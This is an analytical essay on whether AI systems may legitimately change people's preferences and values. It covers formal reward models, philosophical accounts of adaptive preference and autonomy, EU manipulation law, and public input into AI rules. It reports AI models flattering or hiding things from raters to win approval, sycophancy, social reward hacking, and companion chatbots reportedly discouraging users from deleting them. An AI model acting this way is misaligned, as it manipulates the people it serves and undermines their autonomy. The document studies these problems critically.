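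Recommender systems that learn from clicks over many visits come close to this, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they preferred. Carroll and colleagues liken this to judging everything by the person's final preferences. The rater has already read an answer when she rates it, so the model can get a high rating by flattering her or hiding something from her. The thumbs-up ratings that made GPT-4o more sycophantic fit this account. But someone who compares two short answers rarely has time to acquire new values, so this kind of training probably rewards mainly influencing her judgement in the moment. An AI companion trained on one person's approval over many months would be closer to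 Bob's case.

One response is to make the AI short-sighted. Over two steps, doing nothing earns Bob's AI 20 points and influencing him earns 0, so it would leave him alone. An AI that looks only one step ahead also can't learn to influence people in ways that take many steps. But it ignores delayed harms too. A misleading headline gets clicks right away but makes readers trust the site less later, and avoiding such clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems that look further ahead. So developers can't make influence safe just by choosing how far ahead the AI looks. Asking users again from time to time what they want isn't enough either, because once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them.

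An AI's influence can also change the values by which people later judge it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, called this performative target shift and suggested that widespread use of AI might gradually make people more accepting of systems that act on their own. If a company asks its customers every year whether its assistant makes too many decisions without consulting them, and fewer complain each time, the survey can't show whether the assistant has improved or the customers have got used to it.

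Großmann also argues for judging alignment by a target fixed in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what someone could have known at the time. If the company kept applying its first customers' standard, it would notice the shift, but it would also be treating those customers as the authority on how independent an assistant should be, even though they had hardly used one.

### Eight notions of alignment

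A Dynamic Reward Markov decision process describes how a person may change but doesn't specify what the AI should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Most add up a person's scores over time but differ in which θ they use to calculate the scores.

| Notion | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the person as she is then | Rewards turning her into someone who is easier to please |
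| Final reward | The person as she is at the end, judging every step | Ignores her earlier objections, so it gives even more reason to influence her |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | Can lock in her first preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve further, and can still reward harmful influence |
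| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, judging only the next step | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly, and serving these preferences can destroy them |
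| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have, each with a veto | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |

Initial reward judges outcomes by the person's original preferences. It gives the AI no credit for winning over the person's later self, but it can still lead the AI to change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and if he became a poet he would hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 points per step by his new preferences. Natural shifts reward uses the preferences he would have had without the AI, and it has the same result because he would have kept his ambition. An AI can therefore change someone's preferences by serving their original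 ones, even if it gets no reward for the change.

Carroll and colleagues judge that the AI should leave both Derek and Bob alone, but maximizing real-time reward or initial reward doesn't always lead it to do so. An AI that maximizes real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because his misery as a poet counts against pushing him, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. An AI that maximizes initial reward leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, but it pushes Derek to become a poet. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when this AI arrives, it acts to keep him that way, even if he later changes his mind by chance.

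ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to avoid choosing between a person's different selves. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. For both Bob and Derek, this leaves only inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if an AI has no unambiguously good action to take, its developers may need to ask whether to build it at all.

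Inaction is also hard to define. For an AI companion, it could mean that the product doesn't exist, that it stays silent, or that it chats without encouraging attachment. Withdrawing the product after a year of daily use would be a drastic action.

An AI's influence can also be troubling when all of a person's possible preferences favor the result. In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. His evaluation of his own situation then falls from −1 to −5, because he now worries about water. ParetoUD still permits this, since drinking two units ranks above drinking one under each of his possible sets of preferences, including the anxious ones. Those preferences concern only how much he drinks,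 and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no direct way to express meta-preferences, such as whether he should become an anxious person.

### A worked example

A smaller, invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose an AI companion can either leave its user's preferences alone or shift them by encouraging her to want more of its company. Each action gets two scores, one based on her earlier preferences and one based on the later preferences that the shift would produce.

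| Judged by | Leave alone | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | 6 | 2 |
| Later preferences | 1 | 9 |

If the earlier self decides, the companion should leave her alone, because she gives that option 6 and being shifted 2. A designer might instead judge each outcome by the self it produces. Leaving her alone keeps the earlier self, who gives being left alone 6, and shifting her produces the later self, who gives being shifted 9, so the companion should shift her. It should also shift her if both selves count equally, because the total for shifting is 11 (2 + 9) and the total for leaving her alone is 7 (6 + 1).

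With two selves, Pettigrew's method gives the earlier self a weight of w and the later self 1 − w. Leaving her alone then scores 6w + 1(1 − w), and shifting her scores 2w + 9(1 − w). Leaving her alone scores higher only if w is more than two thirds. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above or below two thirds, which is enough to choose between the two options. ParetoUD needs no weights, and it rules out the shift because the earlier self gives it 2, which is worse than the 6 she gives to inaction.

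These results also assume that a point means the same to both selves. If the later self marks twice as generously, her scores should be halved, to 0.5 and 4.5. Judging each outcome by the self it produces then favours leaving her alone, by 6 to 4.5, and equal weights give a tie at 6.5, even though each self still ranks the two actions as before. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between selves make sense. They add that selves who knew the method could exaggerate. The earlier Bob could inflate his objection until it outweighed his later enthusiasm, the later Bob could inflate his enthusiasm in reply, and so on.

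The halving doesn't affect ParetoUD or the earlier self's own choice, because both use only comparisons within one self. Both also favour the preferences she already has, so someone who chooses either approach for its mathematical robustness also sides with the status quo, perhaps unintentionally.

### Limiting how the AI may change people

In Constructive Alignment, Kanwal and Tran regard influence as unavoidable and often good, and they object that ParetoUD would usually recommend inaction in practice. They propose that the AI maximise its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to limits on how it may change her. They call these limits meta-preferences, although they don't require any particular user to have expressed them.

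One limit concerns conflict between the layers of her preferences, from momentary wants up to abstract values. Inner coherence requires that

Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh

Here D_coh measures how much the layers disagree at time t in situation s_t, γ is a number up to 1 that can give less weight to conflicts further in the future, and ε_coh is the most total conflict the AI may cause. Suppose a companion user values time with her sister but chats with the companion every evening instead. Her layers conflict, and an AI could help by making it easier to call her sister. In a similar case, Kanwal and Tran suggest revising the lower layer to support the higher one. But the formula counts only the amount of disagreement, so she would satisfy it equally well if she stopped caring about her sister.

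Reflective endorsement is the requirement that she should not regret how things went:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the whole course of events, and θ_T is her preferences at the end, time T. D_refl is high if, by those final preferences, she would have preferred a readily available alternative. In the invented example, both actions pass this test. If the companion leaves her alone, her final preferences are the earlier ones, which favour leaving her alone by 6 to 2. If it shifts her, her final preferences are the later ones, which favour the shift by 9 to 1. Like Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, the endorsement test can rule out changes that people come to regret, but not changes that make people glad they happened. Kanwal and Tran mention that the test could instead cover a period of time. That would help with a brief infatuation but not with a lasting attachment.

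They have another constraint for this problem, bounded influence. It compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy, π, with what they would be under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

E is the expected (average) preference state, and d is the distance between the two averages. B is the budget for total influence, and δ_max is the limit for any one step. If a companion kept its user's preferences 3 units away from the baseline for ten steps, it would use 30 units. A budget of 20 would forbid this and a budget of 40 would allow it. The formula gives no reason to prefer either, so someone must set the budget.

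Someone must also choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since an AI might need to change those preferences to help. The distance has no direction, so learning to value honesty could use as much of the budget as learning to value flattery. And because the formula compares averages, an AI that was equally likely to make someone much more or much less sociable might use hardly any of the budget.

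Their fourth constraint, epistemic integrity, forbids the AI to increase the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. People still need a standard of evidence to apply it, but they don't need to decide whether her January preferences outrank her December ones. The constraint would forbid a companion to tell her falsely that her sister dislikes her, but would still allow it to be charming every evening.

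Kanwal and Tran describe the measures, tolerances and baseline as modelling choices that reflect value judgements as well as empirical assumptions, and they leave most of these choices open. This gives critics more to inspect than a single target for approval would. A regulator could ask a company what budget it had set and why.

### Keeping up with a changing society

A person's preferences may also need to change because her society does. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. For each user, V stands for her values, M for the assistant's picture of them, and E for the values that would serve her best in her current social environment. Leaving aside her friends' influence and random variation, the model is:

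rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user's values towards its estimate of them with strength α, and experience pulls them towards E with strength w. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. While her values are changing, the estimate lags behind them, so the assistant pulls her back towards her earlier values.

If E moves at a steady speed v, her values end up trailing it by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the researchers' default settings (0.1 for α and λ, 0.05 for w and 0.002 for v), this distance is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's pull. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences the user. They prove that under a steady drift any increase in α makes the user worse off. They interpret this result, in Pettigrew's terms, as what happens when an assistant gives all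 the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

The proof depends heavily on how the researchers set up the model. The basic assistant can only pull people towards their past. It can't warn them that the world is changing or introduce them to an argument they haven't heard, so it is unsurprising that the best level of influence is close to none.

In what the researchers call a trust trap, users and their assistants can drift out of touch with the world together, while the good match between them hides the problem. The gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, or 0.02 at the default settings, however strong the pull is. Users in the model decide whether to rely on the assistant by how well it matches them, and with a gap this small they rely on it more than 99% of the time.

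The researchers also simulated a sudden change in E. Users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stayed far behind and kept using their assistants. They call this value lock-in, but they prove in an appendix that the effect of a single shock always fades in the basic model. At the default rates, the equations imply that the slowest part of the error takes about 46 steps to shrink by 63% with the weak pull and about 128 with the strong one. The basic model therefore shows a long delay in adapting, which is easier to correct than lock-in.

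In one extension of the model, institutions also respond to what people value. If assistants slow the change in people's values, institutions change more slowly too, which the researchers call double stagnation. They propose that an assistant should influence its user less when her values are far from E, and update its model of her faster. In a simulated shock, this let users move on from their outdated values much sooner.

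The remedy requires the assistant to know where E is, and the model assumes that moving towards E is good. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can be false, for instance when protections for human rights weaken. Suppose a government starts rewarding people who inform on their neighbours. E moves towards informing, and the adaptive assistant drops its user's old scruples so that she can fit in, whereas the stubborn assistant might have preserved them. When institutions respond to users, E also partly follows the average user's values, so the assistants help to change the standard used to judge them.

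### The same numbers with a different story

These models all need someone to supply a standard, whether it is a privileged θ, an influence budget or E. Carroll and colleagues use a second version of Bob's case to argue that even a better model could not calculate this standard from the facts about a person's preferences.

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers and the same transitions. But many people who would object to what the AI does to Bob would be glad to see it nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so those people would think it gets at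 least one of them wrong.

A fair criticism of the model is that it leaves out what makes the cases different, perhaps whether what the AI showed Bob was true, or whether Diana had signed up for the nudges. Kanwal and Tran's constraint on factual error is one way to act on this criticism. But somebody has to decide that truth and consent matter, and how much compared with satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that designers could anticipate every such consideration for a system that talks to people about everything.

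Another reply is that a designer could include θ in the state and use one reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues show that this is always possible once someone has chosen what to maximise. The designer records the whole history in the state and gives a single reward at the end, equal to the value of that history by the chosen standard. An ordinary Markov decision process can therefore implement any answer to the question of whose preferences count, including terrible ones, so we can't use it to tell good answers from bad.

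A formal model therefore shows where a normative choice is needed, but people still have to make it. The model is useful even so. A company that claims to give users what they want has to specify which time's preferences it means, and it can learn before building anything that its answer would ruin Derek or corrupt Bob. People who disagree can find out whether their disagreement affects the decision, as with the two-thirds threshold. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI can strike acceptable compromises, because people often manage to help each other through changes in preferences without any theory of which self should count. Someone helping a friend through such a change usually knows how the friend's current preferences formed, and Bob's and Diana's numbers lack that information.

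## Can a change of values be judged by how it came about?

If people object to what happened to Bob but not to what happened to Diana, the reason may be how each changed. On this view, a value change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever values result. This would help the legislator in the companion case, because she would only have to find out what happened between January and December, rather than decide whether January's values were better than December's.

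### The fox and the grapes

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an adaptive preference, and he used the idea to criticize utilitarianism, which judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, similarly argue that freedom may be valuable even to people under a severely oppressive regime who lack the courage to desire it. If a lonely man who has given up on meeting anyone says he prefers his chatbot, his preference may have formed in the same way as the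 fox's.

Adjusting one's desires to one's limits is not always a mistake. A runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and teach himself to love it. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy. But he has trouble explaining how the swimmer differs from the fox who decides the grapes are sour, since both changed what they wanted because something was out of reach.

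Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three explanations in Elster's work for why adaptation threatens autonomy when character planning doesn't, and rejects them all. Elster describes adaptation as a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. He also describes it as unconscious, but people become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks that this threatens their autonomy. Finally, he suggests that meta-preferences guide character planning, while mere drives produce adaptation. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. Getting rid of them would satisfy her meta-preference but make her less autonomous.

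Colburn's answer is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly keep believing the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were too high, whereas the swimmer can know exactly why he swims and still love it. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) looks at the result instead, and argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. But a companion could make its user's preferences coherent by getting her to stop caring about her sister, so Colburn's answer is more useful here.

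### Whether a desire is one's own

Historical accounts of autonomy generalise this concern with origins. Older accounts, such as Gerald Dworkin's, hold that people are autonomous if they can reflect on their desires and accept or change them in light of their higher-order preferences. Friedman's obedient wife is a problem for such accounts because her upbringing shaped her higher-order preferences too. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman therefore asked how a desire developed. Roughly, he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. He also required that her reflection be unimpaired and that she not be deceiving herself.

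This differs from the reflective endorsement formula, which depends on whether the companion user is glad of the result. She might be glad in December that she has the companion, then learn that the company had designed it to sound hurt whenever she said goodnight. She could still enjoy the companion and object to how she came to want it.

### Ammann's value change problem

Ammann (2023) brings this way of thinking to AI in *Premise one* and the other essays in the same series. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* condenses the argument into three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI is increasingly able to affect how they change. It follows that developers should avoid building systems that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. Ammann calls this the value change problem.

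For the first premise, Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change. People may replace a value, as when someone stops eating meat because she comes to think that animals matter morally. They may add a value, such as compassion. Or they may refine one, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Her main argument is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never considered. Nobody is born with a view about AI companions, so anyone who has such a view must have formed it.

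A sceptic could reply that people's fundamental values stay fixed and that only their ideas about how to realise them change. On this view, someone who learns to love poetry has only found a new source of pleasure. The view is hard to refute because almost any change can be redescribed that way. Ammann makes a similar complaint about the theory that children already hold their adult values in latent form, because the theory doesn't help predict what those values will be. The sceptic's reply wouldn't help the legislator either, because the companion user's two answers about restricting companions would still conflict even if she had wanted only happiness all along.

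To support the second premise, Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. One man finds it boring but suspects that his friend hears something in it that he doesn't, so he keeps going to concerts until he hears it too. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, in which a person works towards a value that they only dimly grasp. A woman joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Most people would find the first change acceptable and the second objectionable, although both end with the same love of jazz. Ammann explains this by arguing that the man determined the change himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. She thinks self-determination comes in degrees and offers it as a starting point, not a complete theory.

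The third premise also covers a risk that people worried about manipulation tend to overlook, which is that AI can keep people's values from changing when they should. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants by the company's existing criteria. A human recruiter might have met an unusual candidate and realised the company had been looking for the wrong things, but an efficient screening system would reject him before anyone met him. Ammann draws here on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that when people express a value as an explicit measure, they stop noticing what the measure omits. An assistant that recommends hobbies to fit its user's known tastes could narrow her life in the same way. So an AI whose only influence on people's values was to hold them in place would still fail Ammann's test, and a regulator who demanded such an AI would be encouraging lock-in.

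### Music, companionship and prejudice

Ammann also considers someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender keeps suggesting videos about it. He didn't seek out jazz, and the company behind the recommender profits from his attention. But he could have skipped the videos, and he probably wouldn't mind if someone explained the algorithm to him. Christman's test seems to permit the change, while Ammann's test makes it partly legitimate. Liking jazz has few consequences, so few people would care which test is right. They might care a great deal if the recommender had led him by the same steps to love military music and then war. A test based only on process has to treat both changes the same way, so anyone who finds only the second troubling is judging the result.

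The companion user chose to start and could have stopped on any evening. But dependence reduces the ability to stop, so her control over the change may have shrunk as it went on. If so, by Ammann's criterion, the change became less legitimate over the year, with no obvious date on which it became illegitimate. Regulators could gather evidence by asking a sample of users to cut down for a month and recording how many of those who wanted to do so succeeded. If most managed easily, their continued use would look more like a choice.

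Suppose a man who distrusts immigrants argues with a chatbot about crime. The chatbot prompts him for his reasons and shows him accurate figures, and over several conversations he gives up the prejudice. This seems the most clearly legitimate of the three changes, yet it fits the idea of self-determination badly. He did not aspire to be less prejudiced, and he would have refused an offer to change him. The change seems acceptable because the chatbot gave him good reasons and he was free to reject them. If it had won him over with an invented story about a heroic immigrant, the method would have been wrong, even though the result might have been just as welcome. Under a process test, a change can therefore be illegitimate even if nearly everyone is glad of it. People accept a similar drawback when a court frees a guilty man because the police fabricated evidence.

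### Moral judgements that change without AI

All three verdicts depend on knowing why somebody changed, which is hard to tell from the person's choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the years of life to be gained, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed between three and five sessions over up to two weeks.

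When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. Tossing a coin each time would produce a rate of about 36%, so on the hardest questions people departed from their usual answer at more than half that rate. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Statistical models of how each person decided in different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though this trend was weak.

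The researchers split participants by how stable their answers and their models were. People whose answers were fairly stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The largest group, 153 people, were unstable in both respects and kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. AI models trained on these people's individual choices mispredicted them about 16 percentage points more often than they mispredicted the most stable group.

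The reason people changed determines what an AI should learn from them. Someone who comes to rely on fewer features may have worked out what she really cares about, so the AI should follow her later answers. Or she may be tired and taking shortcuts, which would make her earlier answers the better guide. Her choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. This is a problem for current practice. A research brief by the IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, observes that most AI systems in wide use rest on the assumption that an AI that follows people's preferences will also respect their values.

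The participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions, and two weeks is too short to observe deep moral change. But the study provides a baseline. If people reverse up to a fifth of their hard moral judgements without any AI trying to influence them, a before-and-after study of a chatbot needs a comparison group to separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary wavering.

### Relationships and the law on manipulation

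AI companions add a difficulty, because the user is fond of the system that influences her. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) propose that developers judge a system by how it behaves within the relationship it forms with its user over time, rather than by single answers. They call this socioaffective alignment. Its opposite is social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to score well on a short-term measure, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of her long-term well-being. They cite reports that Replika's companion chatbots tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

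Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas within a single person, each tied to a basic psychological need. For competence, the dilemma is when an AI should refuse to make things easy now so that its user can do more later. For autonomy, it is how she can determine her own life while her relationship with the AI is reshaping her preferences. For relatedness, the need to feel connected to others, it is how to balance an AI's company against that of people. Kirk and colleagues recommend tools that would flag worrying patterns early and help users notice dynamics they would not endorse if they were aware of them. This is close to Christman's test but has the advantage that the user can apply it while the change is under way. The proposal also relies on a view of what people need, so it is not purely a test of process. They acknowledge that legitimate preference change is still hard to distinguish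 from undue influence in practice.

European law already judges influence partly by how it works. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour. A separate clause bans systems that distort behaviour harmfully by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

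The ban would do little in the three cases. Coming to like jazz harms nobody. The invented story about the immigrant is deceptive, but significant harm to the listener would be hard to show. A companion that falsely told a fragile user it would suffer if she left might well break the law, but one that was only charming every evening probably would not. Charm is neither subliminal nor deceptive, and a lawyer could argue that nobody had made the companion manipulative on purpose. The article also concerns decisions, and a year of conversation may change what someone cares about without leading to any particular decision that a court could examine.

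How much such laws cover depends on what counts as manipulation. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." On one influential definition, manipulation is influence that its target isn't, or couldn't easily be, aware of. The assistant shames the user openly, so a regulator using that definition might ignore it, while one who regarded manipulation as a kind of social pressure would not. Klenk prefers a third definition, on which influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective, with no concern for whether it gives people good reasons. That would cover an AI companion optimised for time spent in conversation, even if it never lied or hid anything. It would also cover much advertising, which may mean that the definition is too broad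 or that much advertising is manipulative.

### Three weaknesses of judging the process

A test that relies on the user's own reflection is less reliable if the AI has changed how she reflects. In December, the companion user may look back over the year and find nothing to object to, but by then she has discussed most of her doubts with the companion. The experiments on flattery and dependence suggest that a person can lose sight of the other side of a question without noticing. Christman's condition that nothing has impaired her reflection is meant to deal with this, but somebody then has to decide what unimpaired reflection would look like. This is the old difficulty with ideal advisers on a smaller scale, and it is somewhat easier here because an investigator need only look for specific impairments, such as false beliefs or an inability to describe the opposing view, without imagining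 a perfect version of the user.

Self-determination is also a value, and people disagree about it. Many religious parents hope their children will absorb a faith before they are old enough to choose one. A secular upbringing is no more self-determined, because young children don't direct their own moral education. The ability to stop partway is not obviously essential either, since new parents can't easily reverse the change in their values and few people call it illegitimate. People might also come to value self-determination less if AI made more of their choices. A defender of self-determination could appeal to John Stuart Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about how to live that they should keep the ability to change their minds. This should persuade anyone who thinks they might be wrong, but it may not persuade people who are certain of their values.

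The hardest case is slow influence that nobody intends. Suppose the companion never lies, reminds its user every day that it is software, and makes cancelling easy. Its developers want only to please their customers. The user would have approved of each small step at the time, approves of them all in retrospect, and succeeds when she tries to cut down for a month. After five years she wants far less human company than before. Her year-by-year history would meet the tests set by Colburn, Christman and the AI Act, and Ammann's criterion gives little reason to object. Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because such effects are hard even to identify.

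Someone who accepts the process test can say that if nothing was wrong with how this woman changed, she has changed her mind about how to live, as people do, and others may regret it but aren't entitled to prevent it. That position is respectable and may be right. Those who can't accept it must think that losing the desire for human company is bad however it happens, and they need a standard for judging outcomes to defend that belief.

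### Agreement on less

The best argument for judging the process is that it requires people to agree on less. Two citizens may never agree on whether friendship with a machine is worth having. But the one who values it would probably not want companies to deceive people into becoming customers, and the one who doesn't could accept that an adult who understood the product and could leave it had made her own choice. They can both support rules that ban false claims that the machine is suffering and require easy cancellation. Ammann borrowed the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy. In politics, people regularly accept the result of an election they lost because they accept how it was run.

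The comparison also shows the limits of agreement. Voters can usually accept the result because somebody settled the rules beforehand and the losers can try again in a few years. Nobody has settled the rules for influencing people's values, and the two citizens may agree about lies and drugs but not about charm, flattery or a well-timed notification. Someone who thinks AI friendship is worthless is likely to see manipulation sooner, so people's views about outcomes can still shape their judgments about process. Still, people probably agree on enough to rule out some of the worst products.

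The legislator therefore has good reason to discount the companion user's December opinion if the company deceived her, or if she tried to stop using the companion and couldn't. If neither happened, her December opinion deserves as much consideration as her January one, and looking at how her opinion changed gives the legislator no further help in choosing between them.

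## Can public procedures supply an agreed standard?

If the companion user's January and December opinions deserve equal consideration, the legislator might use a public procedure to set the rules rather than choose between those opinions herself. She could then defend the rules to both users and non-users by pointing to how people arrived at them. Some procedures are designed to make the first choice of rules fair, while others provide for changing the rules if that choice turns out to be wrong.

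### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI rather than the true moral ones. In his view, people with different moral beliefs could endorse fair principles on reflection.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop the idea in *A Matter of Principle* by arguing that two popular views of alignment are incomplete. One is that AI should do what people intend, and the other is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose the companion user wants help with a letter that will hurt her sister. The AI can't be both helpful and harmless, and the user's intentions don't settle what she owes her sister. Gabriel and Keeling also think that people justify these views in the wrong way. An AI system affects people with different beliefs about what is valuable, so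 its operation needs a justification that takes all of them seriously. They argue that principles chosen through a fair process can have such a justification, and that developers should align AI with those principles.

According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, people would have to actively endorse such principles, which could vary with local customs and the activity. An AI companion in a care home might then be subject to different rules from one for teenagers.

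This approach suits people who disagree with each other, but its implications for someone who disagrees with her past self are less clear. If a fair process considers the claims of everyone affected, somebody has to decide whether the woman as she was in January still has a claim in December.

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls for finding fair principles. People choose principles for a society without knowing what position they will have in it, so they can't favour themselves. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* reports experiments in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of their group. Those who did not know their own position in the group chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew it. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position.

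A legislator would like a standard that people still accept after their values change. These experiments changed only what people knew about their position. People kept their values behind the veil, so a devoted user of AI companions and someone who had never tried one would still choose with different ideas of a good evening. Rawls's own version of the veil also hides people's ideas of a good life from them, which no experimenter can do.

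### Asking the public about AI's rules

Developers have tried asking people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's. DailyAI reported 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with the widest agreement into a constitution, meaning a list of principles for training a model. It overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution and put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

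The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other and did about as well at language and mathematics. Public input can therefore change a model without making it less capable. But the exercise recorded what people wanted in 2023, when few of them had used a chatbot for long.

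In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The model drafted a statement for the group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions were closer together afterwards. This convergence is encouraging if the members came to understand each other better, but less so if the model's wording swayed them.

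More recent exercises have recruited more widely. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. It concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. The researchers chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They also had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

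To turn the disagreements into proposals, an OpenAI researcher read the responses and suggested changes, while an AI model separately looked for patterns and tested possible amendments. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Company reviewers then adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and OpenAI concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

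The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. The Spec may capture what people would want anyway, or ChatGPT users may agree with it because they are used to how ChatGPT behaves. One of the four answers to each prompt came from GPT-4o, which some participants presumably knew well. OpenAI recruited people with varying levels of AI use, so a sensible next step would be to compare heavy users with people who rarely use AI. If only the heavy users agreed with the Spec, familiarity would be a more plausible explanation, though people who already liked such answers might also use ChatGPT more.

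Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, including non-users, in November and December 2025. Among people who used AI at work every day, 46% worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, compared with 62% of those who never did. Yet about a third of people who didn't worry about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable, compared with about a fifth of those who worried. Using AI may have reassured people, or worried people may have avoided it, and the survey can't show which. Either way, a panel's opinion would depend on how many regular users were on it.

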